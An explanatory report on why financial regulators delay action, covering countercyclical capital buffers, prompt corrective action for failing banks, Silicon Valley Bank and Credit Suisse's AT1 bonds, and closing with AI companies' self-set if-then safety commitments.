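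Some economists doubt that a bank will lend more just because regulators allow it to. Abad and Garcia Pascual argue that less profitable banks may prefer to keep the capital. Miettinen and Nier reply that banks often have good reasons to lend in a crisis: they have promised credit lines to existing customers, a customer who can't get more credit may default on old loans, and a bank that turns away good borrowers may lose them to a competitor. But a bank has to honour its credit lines whether or not regulators release the buffer, so the release may matter most to other borrowers, for whom the bank would otherwise have less capital left.

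The pandemic did not test the buffer against heavy losses. Government support kept many borrowers from defaulting, and several regulators restricted dividends when they released the buffer, so banks could not simply pay the capital out to shareholders. The studies give good reason to think that banks with little capital above their requirements lend more after a release. They provide much less evidence about how much a release of 1% or 2% would increase lending in a banking crisis without such government support.

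### Rates in late 2026

More countries now have a buffer they could release, and some set it well above the rate the Basel formula would give. The table shows recent rates and the period each refers to.

| Country | CCyB rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | November 2026 |
| Bulgaria | 2% | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Belgium | 1.25% | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Luxembourg | 0.5% | First quarter of 2026 |
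| United States | 0% | 2025 |

The British figure comes from Yicai's *英国央行：将逆周期缓冲资本率维持在2%不变* (2026), which reported the decision of 26 November to leave the rate unchanged. The Belgian rate appears in RegAlert's *Capital & Prudential regulation in Belgium*. The ECB's *Macroprudential measures* lists announced increases in two other euro area countries. Lithuania's rate will rise to 1.25% in August 2027 and Croatia's to 2.25% in October 2027.

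The Basel formula gives a buffer rate of zero when the credit gap is negative, meaning that credit is lower than usual relative to the size of the economy. Bulgaria, which joined the euro in January 2026, has kept its rate at 2% despite a negative gap, according to BTA's *Bulgaria's Central Bank Keeps Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate for Banks at 2%*. Luxembourg also kept its buffer despite a negative gap because its authorities wanted banks to stay resilient amid economic and geopolitical uncertainty, according to RegAlert's *CSSF Regulation No 25-06 of 30 December 2025* (2025).

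British regulators are considering how to keep the 2% buffer without raising banks' overall capital requirements. On the day they left the rate unchanged, they proposed lowering the total requirement for major banks by about 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). The plan includes considering lower minimum requirements on domestic lending to offset the CCyB. This would let regulators release a larger share of banks' required capital.

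## Why regulators delay raising the buffer

Before the pandemic, most countries with the legal power to require a countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) had left the rate at zero. One explanation is inaction bias, a tendency to put off a measure whose drawbacks are immediate and visible and whose benefits are distant and uncertain. Another is that regulators had good reasons to wait. Outsiders find the two hard to tell apart because both produce a rate of zero.

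### Bias and reasoned waiting

The legal scholar Schammo (2019), in *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision*, defines inaction as a conscious decision not to act by someone who was free to choose. This excludes a regulator who misses a credit boom through incompetence. Schammo does not assume that inaction is a mistake, since a regulator may expect to know more soon or may fear that a higher requirement would cause irreversible losses. But he points out that this fear can equally be a reason to act, because a banking crisis also causes irreversible losses.

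A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two explanations. Suppose that raising the buffer costs the economy 1 unit and saves 30 units if a crisis comes. If the chance of a crisis is 5%, the expected benefit is 1.5 units, so the regulator should raise the buffer. A regulator with inaction bias might give the benefit only half weight, because nobody will thank them for a crisis that never happened. They would then count it as 0.75 units, less than the cost, and leave the rate at zero.

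Now suppose a review due in three months will show whether the chance of a crisis is 9% or 1%, with both equally likely. Acting now brings an average net gain of 0.5. A regulator who waits will raise the buffer only if the chance is 9%, which brings a net gain of 2.7 − 1 = 1.7 half the time, or 0.85 on average. Waiting is better if three months without protection reduce that average gain by less than 0.35. This regulator is waiting for specific news that will arrive soon and could change the decision. If the review confirms the danger and the regulator then finds another reason to wait, bias becomes the more likely explanation.

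A biased regulator is more like the officials who kept postponing the levee repair than like the government on the flood plain. The regulator's delay does not depend on what banks expect, so it is not time inconsistency in Kydland and Prescott's sense.

### Sources of delay

The benefits of bank capital often take many years to become visible, which invites criticism and pressure to loosen the rules, according to *Macroprudential policy should be reshaped, not dismantled* (Bank of Finland Bulletin, 2026). As of May 2026, Finland had never raised its CCyB above zero, while the other Nordic countries had rates of 2% to 2.5%. Inaction bias could explain the difference, but so could the absence of credit overheating in Finland, since overheating is the usual ground for raising the buffer. Finnish banks must also hold a separate 1% buffer against lasting weaknesses, such as high household debt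 and a banking sector dominated by a few large firms.

Finland's loosening of its mortgage rules is clearer evidence of political pressure. In 2025 the government called the country's housing finance rules the strictest in the Nordic region, which the Bulletin disputes after comparing the Nordic countries' rules. In 2026 Finland extended the maximum mortgage term from 30 to 40 years and raised the borrowing limit for buyers who already owned a home from 90% to 95% of the value of their collateral. The central bank publishes the Bulletin and has an interest in defending such rules, but the changes are a matter of record.

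Banks and their trade associations press for lower requirements too. The head of Finance Finland, an industry group, argues in its *Banking regulation is functionally stable but unnecessarily complex* that capital requirements reduce banks' ability to lend and finance growth. The governor of the Bank of Finland disagrees, as does Claudia Buch, who chairs banking supervision at the European Central Bank (ECB). Buch told a Brussels conference in September 2026 that looser standards were unlikely to stimulate lending, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bce*. These exchanges show that the industry lobbies, but not that lobbying has kept any particular country's buffer at zero.

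Regulators also lack a good measure of their success. Schammo cites the economist Claudio Borio's observation that price stability is much easier to measure than financial stability. A central bank that sets interest rates too low can usually see the mistake in inflation figures within a year or two. A regulator who wrongly leaves the buffer at zero may see no sign of the mistake for a decade, because years without a crisis are common even when banks have too little capital.

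Governments and banks have also expected regulators to prove that danger is near. Miettinen and Nier write that policymakers had to show evidence of excessive credit and looming risks before they could introduce a buffer. Such evidence may not exist. Miettinen and Nier cite Behn and others (2023), who found that banks lost substantial amounts even in crises that no credit boom had preceded. Even an unbiased regulator who had to meet this standard of proof would have entered those crises without a buffer.

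As a remedy, the economist Charles Goodhart proposed that regulators publish a set of indicators and, whenever one crossed its threshold, either act or explain publicly why they had not. Officials would keep their discretion, but they would be open to criticism for doing nothing as well as for acting. The remedy would work only as well as the indicators, though, and regulators could learn to write convincing excuses.

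None of this proves that inaction bias is widespread. Schammo accepts the concern without trying to test it, partly because decisions not to act are harder to observe than actions.

### Financial stability committees

Delay is also easier when several authorities share responsibility, since each can leave an unpopular decision to the others. In the banking union, the group of countries whose largest banks the ECB supervises, national authorities set the buffers and the ECB can add to them (ECB, *Simplification of the European prudential regulatory, supervisory and reporting framework*, 2025). This power was meant to guard against national inaction, but the ECB has much the same incentives as national regulators, because it too would face complaints at once and see the benefits much later. GlobalCapital's *ECB bemoans states' missing capital buffers* reports that a member of the ECB's supervisory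 board criticised countries for failing to introduce the CCyB, even though the ECB had the legal power to act itself.

Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, tested whether such arrangements affect the use of the buffer in 58 countries. Before the 2008 crisis, 12 of these countries had a financial stability committee, which typically brings together the central bank, bank regulators and the finance ministry. By 2017, 47 had one. Edge and Liang classed only 13 of the committees as strong, meaning that they had a basis in legislation, a designated chair, a voting procedure and some means of getting action, such as their own tools or the power to make other agencies comply or explain.

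Fourteen of the 58 countries used the CCyB between 2015 and May 2019. Edge and Liang used a logit model to estimate how various factors changed the probability that a country's rate was above zero. After allowing for credit growth and other economic conditions, they found that countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest. Twenty-nine committees had four or more member agencies, and their countries were less likely to use the buffer than countries where a single agency was responsible.

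The probability of raising the buffer was highest, at around 45% to 50%, where the committee or the finance ministry could set it or the committee had a formal advisory role. That was about three times as high as in countries where the existing bank regulator set it. This counts against the view that political pressure is the main cause of delay, since finance ministers are politicians. Edge and Liang suggest that bank regulators kept their traditional focus on individual banks, while bodies new to the task had to set up a process for assessing the whole system.

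A country badly hurt in 2008 might both create a strong committee and raise its buffer, without either causing the other. Edge and Liang therefore controlled for the severity of each country's banking crisis, measured by the public cost of rescuing banks or by the peak share of bad loans, and the differences remained. They also found that strong committees had no effect on the capital surcharges that countries set for their most important banks, where the Basel rules leave less to decide. If countries with strong committees simply preferred high capital requirements, one would expect them to set higher surcharges too.

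These checks make a causal effect plausible, but the evidence comes from only 14 countries, and repeated decisions by one country add less information than decisions by different countries would. A government that already intended to use the buffer may also have set up a strong committee to do so, and controlling for past losses would not rule this out. The study also does not assess whether the countries that raised the buffer were right to do so.

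### The American case for zero

The Federal Reserve completed its rule for the buffer in 2016 and has never raised the rate. American officials argued that stress tests and other requirements already kept enough capital in large banks throughout the cycle. Banks with a permanent requirement of 10% have as much capital to absorb losses as banks with a permanent requirement of 8% and a CCyB of 2%, so a zero rate does not show that a regulator has neglected the risk. But only a regulator that has raised the CCyB can lower the total requirement to 8% in a crisis by releasing the buffer. High permanent requirements therefore address the risk that banks will fail better than the risk that they will stop lending.

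A column in American Banker goes further and recommends that regulators consider abolishing the American buffer. The buffer applies only to banks with more than $250 billion of assets or more than $10 billion of foreign exposures, though the next weakness may lie in smaller banks. The Federal Reserve can also demand more capital from any bank it supervises without using the buffer. The main objection is that raising the buffer might prompt investors to sell. The Federal Reserve has said it will activate the buffer when vulnerabilities are "meaningfully above normal", so raising it would amount to an official warning. On this view, the Federal Reserve could not raise the buffer at any point in the business cycle without doing harm.

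European experience counts against this as a general claim. From July 2022 to September 2023, the ECB raised its deposit rate from −0.5% to 4%, and credit and property prices fell. An ECB bulletin from August 2025 reports that several euro area countries still increased their capital buffers in this period, and describes the downturn as orderly. The column concedes that some countries raise the buffer because times are good, not because they see danger. Its objection is therefore much stronger against a buffer that regulators reserve for emergencies than against the CCyB in general.

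The column instead recommends an idea from Randal Quarles, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve. Large American banks must meet a stress capital buffer, an extra capital requirement based on their simulated losses in a severe recession. Quarles suggested raising the buffer's minimum, which would raise the requirement for every bank whose own buffer was below the new minimum, without the Federal Reserve having to announce a danger. Raising the minimum would help lending in a crisis only if the Federal Reserve were willing to lower it again, and then it would work much like a CCyB.

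### A positive rate in normal times

A positive neutral buffer is a CCyB that regulators set above zero in normal times, before any sign of excessive credit. When the rate starts at zero, as it usually does, a regulator who does nothing leaves banks without a buffer. Once a positive neutral buffer is in place, it stays there unless someone makes the case for lowering it. Investors also have no reason to be alarmed when regulators raise the rate to its normal level.

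The Basel Committee said in September 2022 that it supported countries that chose this approach. It kept adoption voluntary, so a country can still follow the international standard with a normal rate of zero.

Miettinen and Nier describe how such a buffer would move through four phases. The rates in this table are invented.

| Phase | CCyB rate | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times | Rises from 0% to 1% | Lack of capital is not holding back lending |
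| Growing risk | Rises from 1% to 2% | Early warning signs, such as rapid credit growth |
| Financial stress | Falls to 0% | Requirements would otherwise restrict lending |
| Recovery | Stays at 0% | Banks are still absorbing losses |

Regulators have to predict a crisis only before raising the buffer from 1% to 2%. If they miss the warning signs, banks still have the first 1%.

For countries without the data or staff to manage all this, Miettinen and Nier suggest a simpler on-off design, with one fixed rate in normal times and a zero rate in serious stress. Officials would no longer have to make the hardest judgement, which is when a boom has become dangerous. They would still have to decide when stress was serious enough to cut the rate, so the design is not an automatic trigger.

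The normal rate can depend on weaknesses in banks' existing loans. If many households have variable-rate mortgages, for instance, a jump in interest rates would cause more defaults, so banks need a larger buffer. Miettinen and Nier think emerging economies may need higher normal rates than rich ones because their crises are less closely tied to credit booms and more often come from abroad.

The cost depends largely on how fast banks have to build the buffer. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets earns $1.5 billion a year and usually pays $1 billion of it to shareholders. A new 1% buffer would require $1 billion of extra capital. The bank could build this up over two years by halving its dividend, but if it had only one year, it would have to cancel the dividend or cut lending. Shareholders therefore bear most of the cost of a gradual increase, which helps explain why banks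 object even if borrowers hardly notice.

Other things equal, a positive neutral buffer also raises the total capital that banks need. Regulators can offset this by cutting permanent requirements that cover the same risks, as Britain did in 2020 after it chose 2% as its normal rate.

### European reforms

European officials have been working towards something similar, partly for a different reason. Eurofi's *Macroprudential framework review* (2026), a summary of a March 2026 panel, records growing agreement that the EU's system of buffers has become too complex and varies too much between countries.

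In December 2025 the ECB's Governing Council endorsed a plan to merge the EU's five capital buffers into two. The first would combine the CCyB with the systemic risk buffer, which covers lasting weaknesses, and regulators could release it in a crisis. The second would stay in place permanently. Countries would calculate both using common methods, possibly starting from an EU-wide stress test. The ECB wanted to reduce the number of requirements without lowering them, according to Zawya's *ECB proposes simpler bank capital rules*. The changes need EU legislation, which the European Commission was expected to propose only at a later stage, according to the Bank of Finland Bulletin in May 2026.

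According to the Bulletin, the new releasable buffer would probably resemble a positive neutral CCyB. If regulators in Finland carried over the present rates of zero and 1% unchanged, the releasable buffer would be 1%. They would no longer need to find a credit boom to justify the buffer. Common methods would also make it harder for one country to stay at zero without a good reason. The plan does less about divided responsibility, since national authorities would still make most decisions and the ECB could still add to the requirements they set. Reopening the law also gives banks a chance to argue for lower requirements.

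While the reform is pending, the ECB has asked countries to keep their existing buffers. In July, the ECB's *Governing Council statement on macroprudential policies* (2026) found no sign that capital requirements were restricting credit. It allowed for targeted changes in response to lasting shifts in the sources of risk, as long as banks remained about as resilient overall. By November every country in the banking union had some form of releasable buffer, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). Some of these are systemic risk buffers, like the 1% buffer Cyprus will introduce on 31 December 2026.

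### Releasing and rebuilding

A positive neutral buffer removes much of the bias against having a buffer at all, but regulators still have to decide when to release it and when to rebuild it.

Regulators face the same problem when they rebuild the buffer after a release. The rate is then zero, and raising it again has immediate costs and distant benefits. Miettinen and Nier would let regulators begin as soon as banks are profitable and lack of capital no longer limits lending. These conditions are easier to demonstrate than a coming crisis, but banks can always argue that the recovery is fragile.

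The record since 2020 is encouraging. Britain, Sweden and Norway all cut their buffer rates in the pandemic and had raised them to 2% or more by 2026. But these countries had been willing to raise the buffer before the pandemic, so their record is weak evidence of what countries that have only recently adopted one will do.

Regulators could also make rebuilding the default. When they release the buffer, they could announce that the rate will return to normal after, say, three years unless they decide otherwise. The date would have to be far enough away for banks to use the capital in the meantime.

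The decision to release the buffer could have the opposite bias, since a regulator might hold on to it for fear that something worse is coming. Regulators acted quickly in 2020, when the pandemic made the need obvious. If bad loans mounted up over two years instead, there would be no such obvious moment to release the buffer.

According to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić said in a speech in Frankfurt on 2 December 2026, *Effective macroprudential policy in an uncertain world*, that a downturn in the financial cycle does not automatically mean countries should release their buffers. The site described this as a change from the ECB's earlier thinking. Vujčić wants countries to keep the buffers for later use if risks to the whole system remain high and banks are not short of capital. He listed high market valuations, rising public debt and geopolitical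 tension as reasons to keep them now, and supported building buffers early and gradually in good times.

His position makes sense if the purpose of a release is to stop capital requirements from restricting lending. When credit falls because firms do not want to borrow, a release achieves little and uses up protection that banks may need a year later. His position also fits the Basel Committee's finding that no single indicator reliably shows when to release the buffer.

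High risk is a poor reason to keep a buffer once banks begin to run short of capital, because risk is usually high during a crisis too. A cautious regulator could cite high risk at every meeting and keep the buffer while banks cut their lending. In the euro area, the ECB could urge that regulator to release the buffer but could not order it to, since the ECB can only make requirements stricter.

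## Mandatory intervention in failing banks

Governments often promise not to rescue failing banks, because lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to care how much risk a bank takes. The promise is hard to keep when a big bank is close to failing, because its collapse may start runs on other banks and cut off credit to firms that never dealt with it.

Suppose a failing bank owes $100 billion and has assets worth $90 billion, so a rescue would cost taxpayers $10 billion. If the failure would do $50 billion of damage to everyone else, almost any government would pay. If an orderly closure limited that damage to $2 billion, the government could reasonably refuse. Money and Banking argues that a no-bailout promise is credible only if letting a bank fail would not be a disaster. Otherwise, a later Congress could repeal even a legal ban, much as Congress approved emergency support for banks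 in 2008.

Regulators can also close a bank while it still has some capital, before the only options are a rescue or a panic. American law has aimed to make them do this since 1991, after a decade in which they waited too long to act.

### The cost of waiting

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and made long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates jumped around 1980, many had to pay more on deposits than their old mortgages earned, and they became insolvent. Regulators loosened the capital rules and let the insolvent thrifts stay open, hoping they would recover. This is forbearance, a supervisor's choice not to enforce a requirement on a weak bank.

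Forbearance is expensive because the owners of an insolvent bank keep the gains from a risky bet, while the deposit insurance fund bears the losses. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. Closing it now costs the fund $5 million and leaves the owners with nothing. If it stays open, the owners can bet on property, with equal chances of ending up with assets worth $105 million or $75 million. They keep $5 million if they win, and the fund pays $25 million if they lose. On average, the owners gain $2.5 million, and the fund's expected cost rises from $5 million to $12.5 million.

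The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1991 that delay had roughly doubled the cost of the thrift crisis. Regulators had treated ordinary banks similarly. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks that struggled to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, regulators neither got the bank to raise its capital nor corrected the underlying problem. They had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks.

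### Prompt corrective action

Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a set of triggers that require regulators to do more as a bank's capital falls. The table shows the five categories with two of the ratios regulators now use. The first ratio compares common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits) with risk-weighted assets. The second, the leverage ratio, compares a slightly broader measure of capital with unweighted total assets. A bank has to pass every test to stay in a category.

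| Category | Common equity ratio | Leverage ratio | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | Nothing extra |
| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 3% | The regulator must also take stronger steps, such as forcing a share issue, a sale or a change of management |
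| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | The regulator must normally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank enters the last category when its tangible equity, which excludes assets such as goodwill, falls to 2% of total assets. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* describes this stage as a countdown in which the bank must find an immediate solution or close. Regulators can extend the 90-day deadline if they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agree that another course would work better. After about nine months, they can keep the bank open only under strict conditions, including solvency.

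The 2% threshold is meant to leave some equity to absorb losses before they reach the insurance fund. If a bank with $1 billion of assets has $20 million of equity, the FDIC can sell it without a loss as long as the assets fetch at least 98% of their stated value.

### The record after 2008

The rules were little tested at first, since no American bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. More than 300 then failed by 2011, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Every failed bank that had gone through prompt corrective action caused a loss, and these losses were about as large, as a share of assets, as those from failed banks that had not.

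*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), a report by the inspectors general of three agencies, found that 489 banks fell below the minimum capital requirements between January 2006 and March 2010. Of these, 291 failed, accounting for 90% of all bank failures. The trigger therefore missed few failures, but it usually came too late to prevent them.

Capital is a late indicator because a bank can be slow to recognise its losses. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $70 million of equity, and its loans to property developers lose $80 million in value. The bank is now insolvent, but if it recognises only $20 million of the loss each quarter, its reported equity falls to 5.1% of assets after one quarter, 3.1% after two and 1.1% after three. It still passes the leverage test for a well-capitalised bank after the first quarter, and it doesn't fall below the 2% line until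 the third. The regulator then has another 90 days to act.

Regulators usually knew about the trouble well before that. GAO found that more than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, for more than a year on average. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or crossed a capital threshold. The inspectors general were somewhat less critical. They reported that most banks that became undercapitalised had already faced formal enforcement, though often after their finances had begun to decline. Regulators found it hard to restrain risky lending while it was still profitable.

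The triggers may still have helped. The downturn was unusually severe, and nobody knows how much the same banks would have lost under the looser practice of the 1980s. The inspectors general concluded that the rules kept weak banks from taking big risks to rebuild their capital and led regulators to close the weakest ones promptly. The evidence supports using the rules to limit forbearance, but not to provide early warning.

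GAO therefore tested other indicators and found that measures of loan quality and liquidity helped predict failure. It recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would force them to act earlier. The regulators generally agreed but did not add any.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was still in the top capital category when it failed on 10 March 2023. Its parent company had reported a common equity ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, nearly twice the 6.5% a bank needs to be classed as well capitalised.

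The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank ignore such losses on bonds it intends to hold to maturity. By the end of that year, these losses had reached about $15 billion, almost as much as the bank's $16 billion of equity. On 8 March it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were about to withdraw some $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank.

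A 90-day countdown is too slow to stop a two-day run. A trigger based on unrealised bond losses could have started the countdown much earlier, because most of the losses had built up by the autumn of 2022. But it would also have given false alarms, since American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on securities at the end of that year and nearly all of them survived. Silicon Valley Bank was more exposed because about 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, which gave its customers good reason to run. An indicator that combined bond losses with uninsured deposits would have singled it out better than either measure alone.

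Supervisors had seen much of the problem at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding on them until November 2022. They began drafting an enforcement agreement in August 2022 but never delivered it.

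The review blamed a culture in which supervisors felt they needed more and more evidence before they acted. That reluctance resembles the inaction bias of regulators who put off raising the capital buffer, though slow procedures could have caused the same delay. Michael Barr, who led the review, favoured tougher regulation, so its account of the causes deserves more caution than its dates. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring the additional triggers GAO had recommended in 2011.

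### The systemic risk exception

The 1991 law also requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least, which makes the promise not to rescue uninsured lenders a legal duty. Depositors therefore normally bear some of the loss on money above the insurance limit.

The systemic risk exception allows regulators to depart from that duty. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend its use in writing, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the President. They must conclude that the cheapest option would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that departing from it would reduce the harm.

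On Sunday 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, both boards voted unanimously to use the exception and the Treasury secretary agreed. The FDIC protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which regulators closed that day. It initially estimated that covering the uninsured deposits would cost about $16 billion, and the law required it to recover the cost through a special charge on banks.

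In the theory of escape clauses, an official who uses one should be worse off for doing so. Here other banks paid, and the officials only had to justify the decision to Congress and face a review by GAO. The voting rules prevent one nervous official from acting alone, but they do less to restrain a government when all the officials voting fear the same panic at once.

Part of the no-bailout promise still held under the exception, because shareholders and most bondholders of the two banks got no protection and senior managers lost their jobs. In 2008 regulators approved the exception for banks that stayed open, including Citigroup. Congress has since limited it to banks that regulators have already closed, so they can no longer use it to save a bank's owners. But large depositors now have a recent reason to expect a rescue.

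### Bonds that absorb losses

Regulators can have a bank's lenders agree in advance to take losses, instead of relying on officials to impose them. After the 2008 crisis, banks began to sell additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which pay interest like ordinary debt but lose their value or turn into shares if the bank gets into serious trouble.

*Strengthening the going-concern role of AT1* (Coelho, Lengwiler and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that holders of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds can be made to take losses. The loss is automatic when the bank's common equity falls below a fixed share of its risk-weighted assets. International rules require a trigger of at least 5.125%, and many countries require 7%. Officials can also impose the loss when they judge that a bank is no longer viable or when the state gives it financial support.

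Automatic triggers and official discretion both tend to come late. At the end of 2024, all 29 of the world's most systemically important banks had to hold common equity of more than 8%, and 14 had to hold more than 10%. A bank that has fallen to 7% has already used up much of its required capital, and its depositors and lenders are probably leaving. Officials also wait, because they want private investors to try to rescue the bank first. Investors then treat official action as a sign that the bank is finished, which gives officials another reason to wait.

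How AT1 bonds absorb losses affects whether shareholders try to avoid the trigger. Suppose a weak but surviving bank has ten shares worth $1 each and $10 of AT1 bonds. If the bank cancels the bonds, the shareholders' stake doubles to $20. If the bonds instead convert into shares at 50 cents each, bondholders get 20 new shares and the old shareholders keep a third of the bank, worth $6.67. That loss gives shareholders a reason to put in new capital before the trigger. However, most banks that use conversion fix the price when they issue the bonds. If that price were $5, bondholders would get only two shares, and the old shareholders would still gain.

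### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds could be written down but not converted into shares. At the end of 2022, the bank's common equity ratio was 14.1%, twice the 7% level that would trigger an automatic write-down. With risk-weighted assets of about 250 billion Swiss francs, it would have had to lose nearly 18 billion francs more to reach that level.

But customers no longer trusted the bank. After repeated scandals and management errors, withdrawals had put it at risk of immediate insolvency by mid-March 2023, according to the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2023). On 19 March the government arranged a takeover of the bank by its rival UBS, backed by emergency loans and a state guarantee. The same day, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to cancel AT1 bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs.

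Credit Suisse (2023) reported a ratio of 20.3% at the end of that month. The ratio had risen because cancelling the bonds turned debt into equity, so anyone relying on it alone would have thought the bank was stronger after one of Europe's biggest bank failures.

Forbearance had also improved the earlier ratios. *Swiss report fingers Finma on Credit Suisse capital ratio* describes a parliamentary inquiry that found the bank would have breached its minimum requirements in 2022 if FINMA had not relaxed them. A trigger is not fully automatic if a supervisor can change how the bank calculates the indicator.

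The bondholders lost everything, while shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. Investors usually expect shareholders to take losses first, and Arthur Cox's *Credit Suisse treatment of AT1s controversial* (2023) reported that European authorities quickly promised to keep to that order. FINMA had a resolution plan that would have wiped out the shareholders too, but did not use it. Central Banking's *Credit Suisse’s AT1 loss hurt regulatory credibility* cites a study arguing that this made investors doubt that regulators would carry out such plans elsewhere. Cancelling the bonds imposed losses on private lenders, but the failure to use the plan showed how hard it is to let a large bank fail in the prescribed way.

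### The court rulings

FINMA (2023) gave two grounds for its order. The bond contracts provided for cancellation if the bank received extraordinary government support, and a government emergency ordinance authorised FINMA to act. About 3,000 investors appealed.

In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court revoked the order. Its *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and that the state had provided liquidity, not capital. The event described in the contracts had therefore not occurred. The court also held that the relevant part of the ordinance violated the constitution, partly because cancelling the bonds took away property without a clear enough basis in law.

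The ruling rests on a distinction between a bank that lacks cash and one that lacks capital. Martino, Perotti and Vos (2026), in *The Swiss Job Undone*, reply that the two problems cannot be separated in a run, because a bank that depends on emergency loans with poor collateral exposes the state to losses. They also fear that supervisors who can lose in court will wait even longer. Their economic argument is persuasive, but investors had bought the bonds on the terms in the contracts. Credit Suisse itself told the authorities by email on the afternoon of 19 March that those terms did not allow cancellation, according to CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025). FINMA could have demanded clearer wording before the bank sold the bonds.

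FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, and the case was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The lower court has suspended the other bondholders' cases in the meantime and has not decided whether anyone gets money back. CDBF notes that just before the rescue the bonds traded at around 30% of face value, or about 5 billion francs, so any compensation could be far below 16.5 billion.

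Two other Supreme Court decisions have favoured the authorities. One upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue and dismissed a claim for damages against the state, as Feller and Frey (2026) report in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*. The other upheld the cancellation of bonuses for senior Credit Suisse managers, finding that the lower court had read the law too narrowly and ignored what legislators intended. Critics make the same complaint about the bond ruling. But the bond case raises separate questions about contracts and property, so the bonus ruling is only a weak guide to its outcome.

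Bondholders also sued Switzerland in New York, where an appeals court rejected their claim in July 2026, according to Frank's *CS-Übernahme* (2026). IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026) reports at least nine notices of dispute under investment treaties.

### An earlier trigger

Martino and colleagues would give supervisors a firmer legal power to act early. Coelho and colleagues doubt that supervisors would use it, since markets would still read the decision as a sign of failure. Coelho and colleagues would keep official discretion for banks that are already failing and set the automatic trigger much higher, perhaps at 10%, or in stages at 13%, 11% and 9%.

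A single trigger at 10% would not have converted any bonds at Credit Suisse, because the bank's reported capital ratio never fell that low. The staged version would have converted the first group of bonds into shares in 2022, because the ratio was 12.6% before the bank raised new capital that autumn. The bank had to offer the new shares in that sale at a 32% discount. The conversion would have added capital about five months before the rescue, but it might also have frightened depositors sooner.

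If the trigger were higher, investors would demand more interest on the bonds, and banks might cut lending to stay above the threshold. Coelho and colleagues reject share prices as a direct trigger because traders could push a price down to force a conversion, a danger similar to the magnet effect. They suggest instead that a sharp fall in market prices should make a bank recalculate its capital at once, without waiting for the quarterly figures. Australia's bank regulator decided to phase out AT1 bonds because it concluded that they are too complex to use in a crisis and might spread panic to other banks.

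## AI companies' commitments to act at set thresholds

Congress wrote the triggers that require American regulators to close failing banks, whereas the leading AI companies write their own triggers, decide whether a model has crossed one, and can change the rules afterwards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, when, in its own judgement, none of its models had yet required a pause.

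### Why people who disagree can accept the same promise

An if-then commitment is a promise to take stated precautions if an AI system shows a stated capability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out the idea in detail. Karnofsky had helped develop it in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He is married to Anthropic's president and has worked at the company full-time since January 2025, so he is not a neutral observer of what it did with the idea.

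His main example is a model that could guide someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer must then make sure that users cannot get such advice and that terrorists cannot steal the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. A developer that can't do both should not deploy or even store the model, so it would probably have to pause development as the threshold gets close.

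A promise to add safeguards once a model has a dangerous capability can appeal to people who disagree about when that will happen. Suppose safeguards cost 10 units and prevent 100 units of harm if a model has the capability. One person puts the chance of such a model within two years at 50%, and another puts it at 2%. The first would pay for safeguards now, for an expected benefit of 50 units, but the second would not, because they expect a benefit of only 2. Both would pay once the capability appeared. Until then the company pays only for tests. If the tests cost 1 unit, even the second person expects a net gain from the promise, of 0.02 × (100 − 10) − 1 = 0.8 units.

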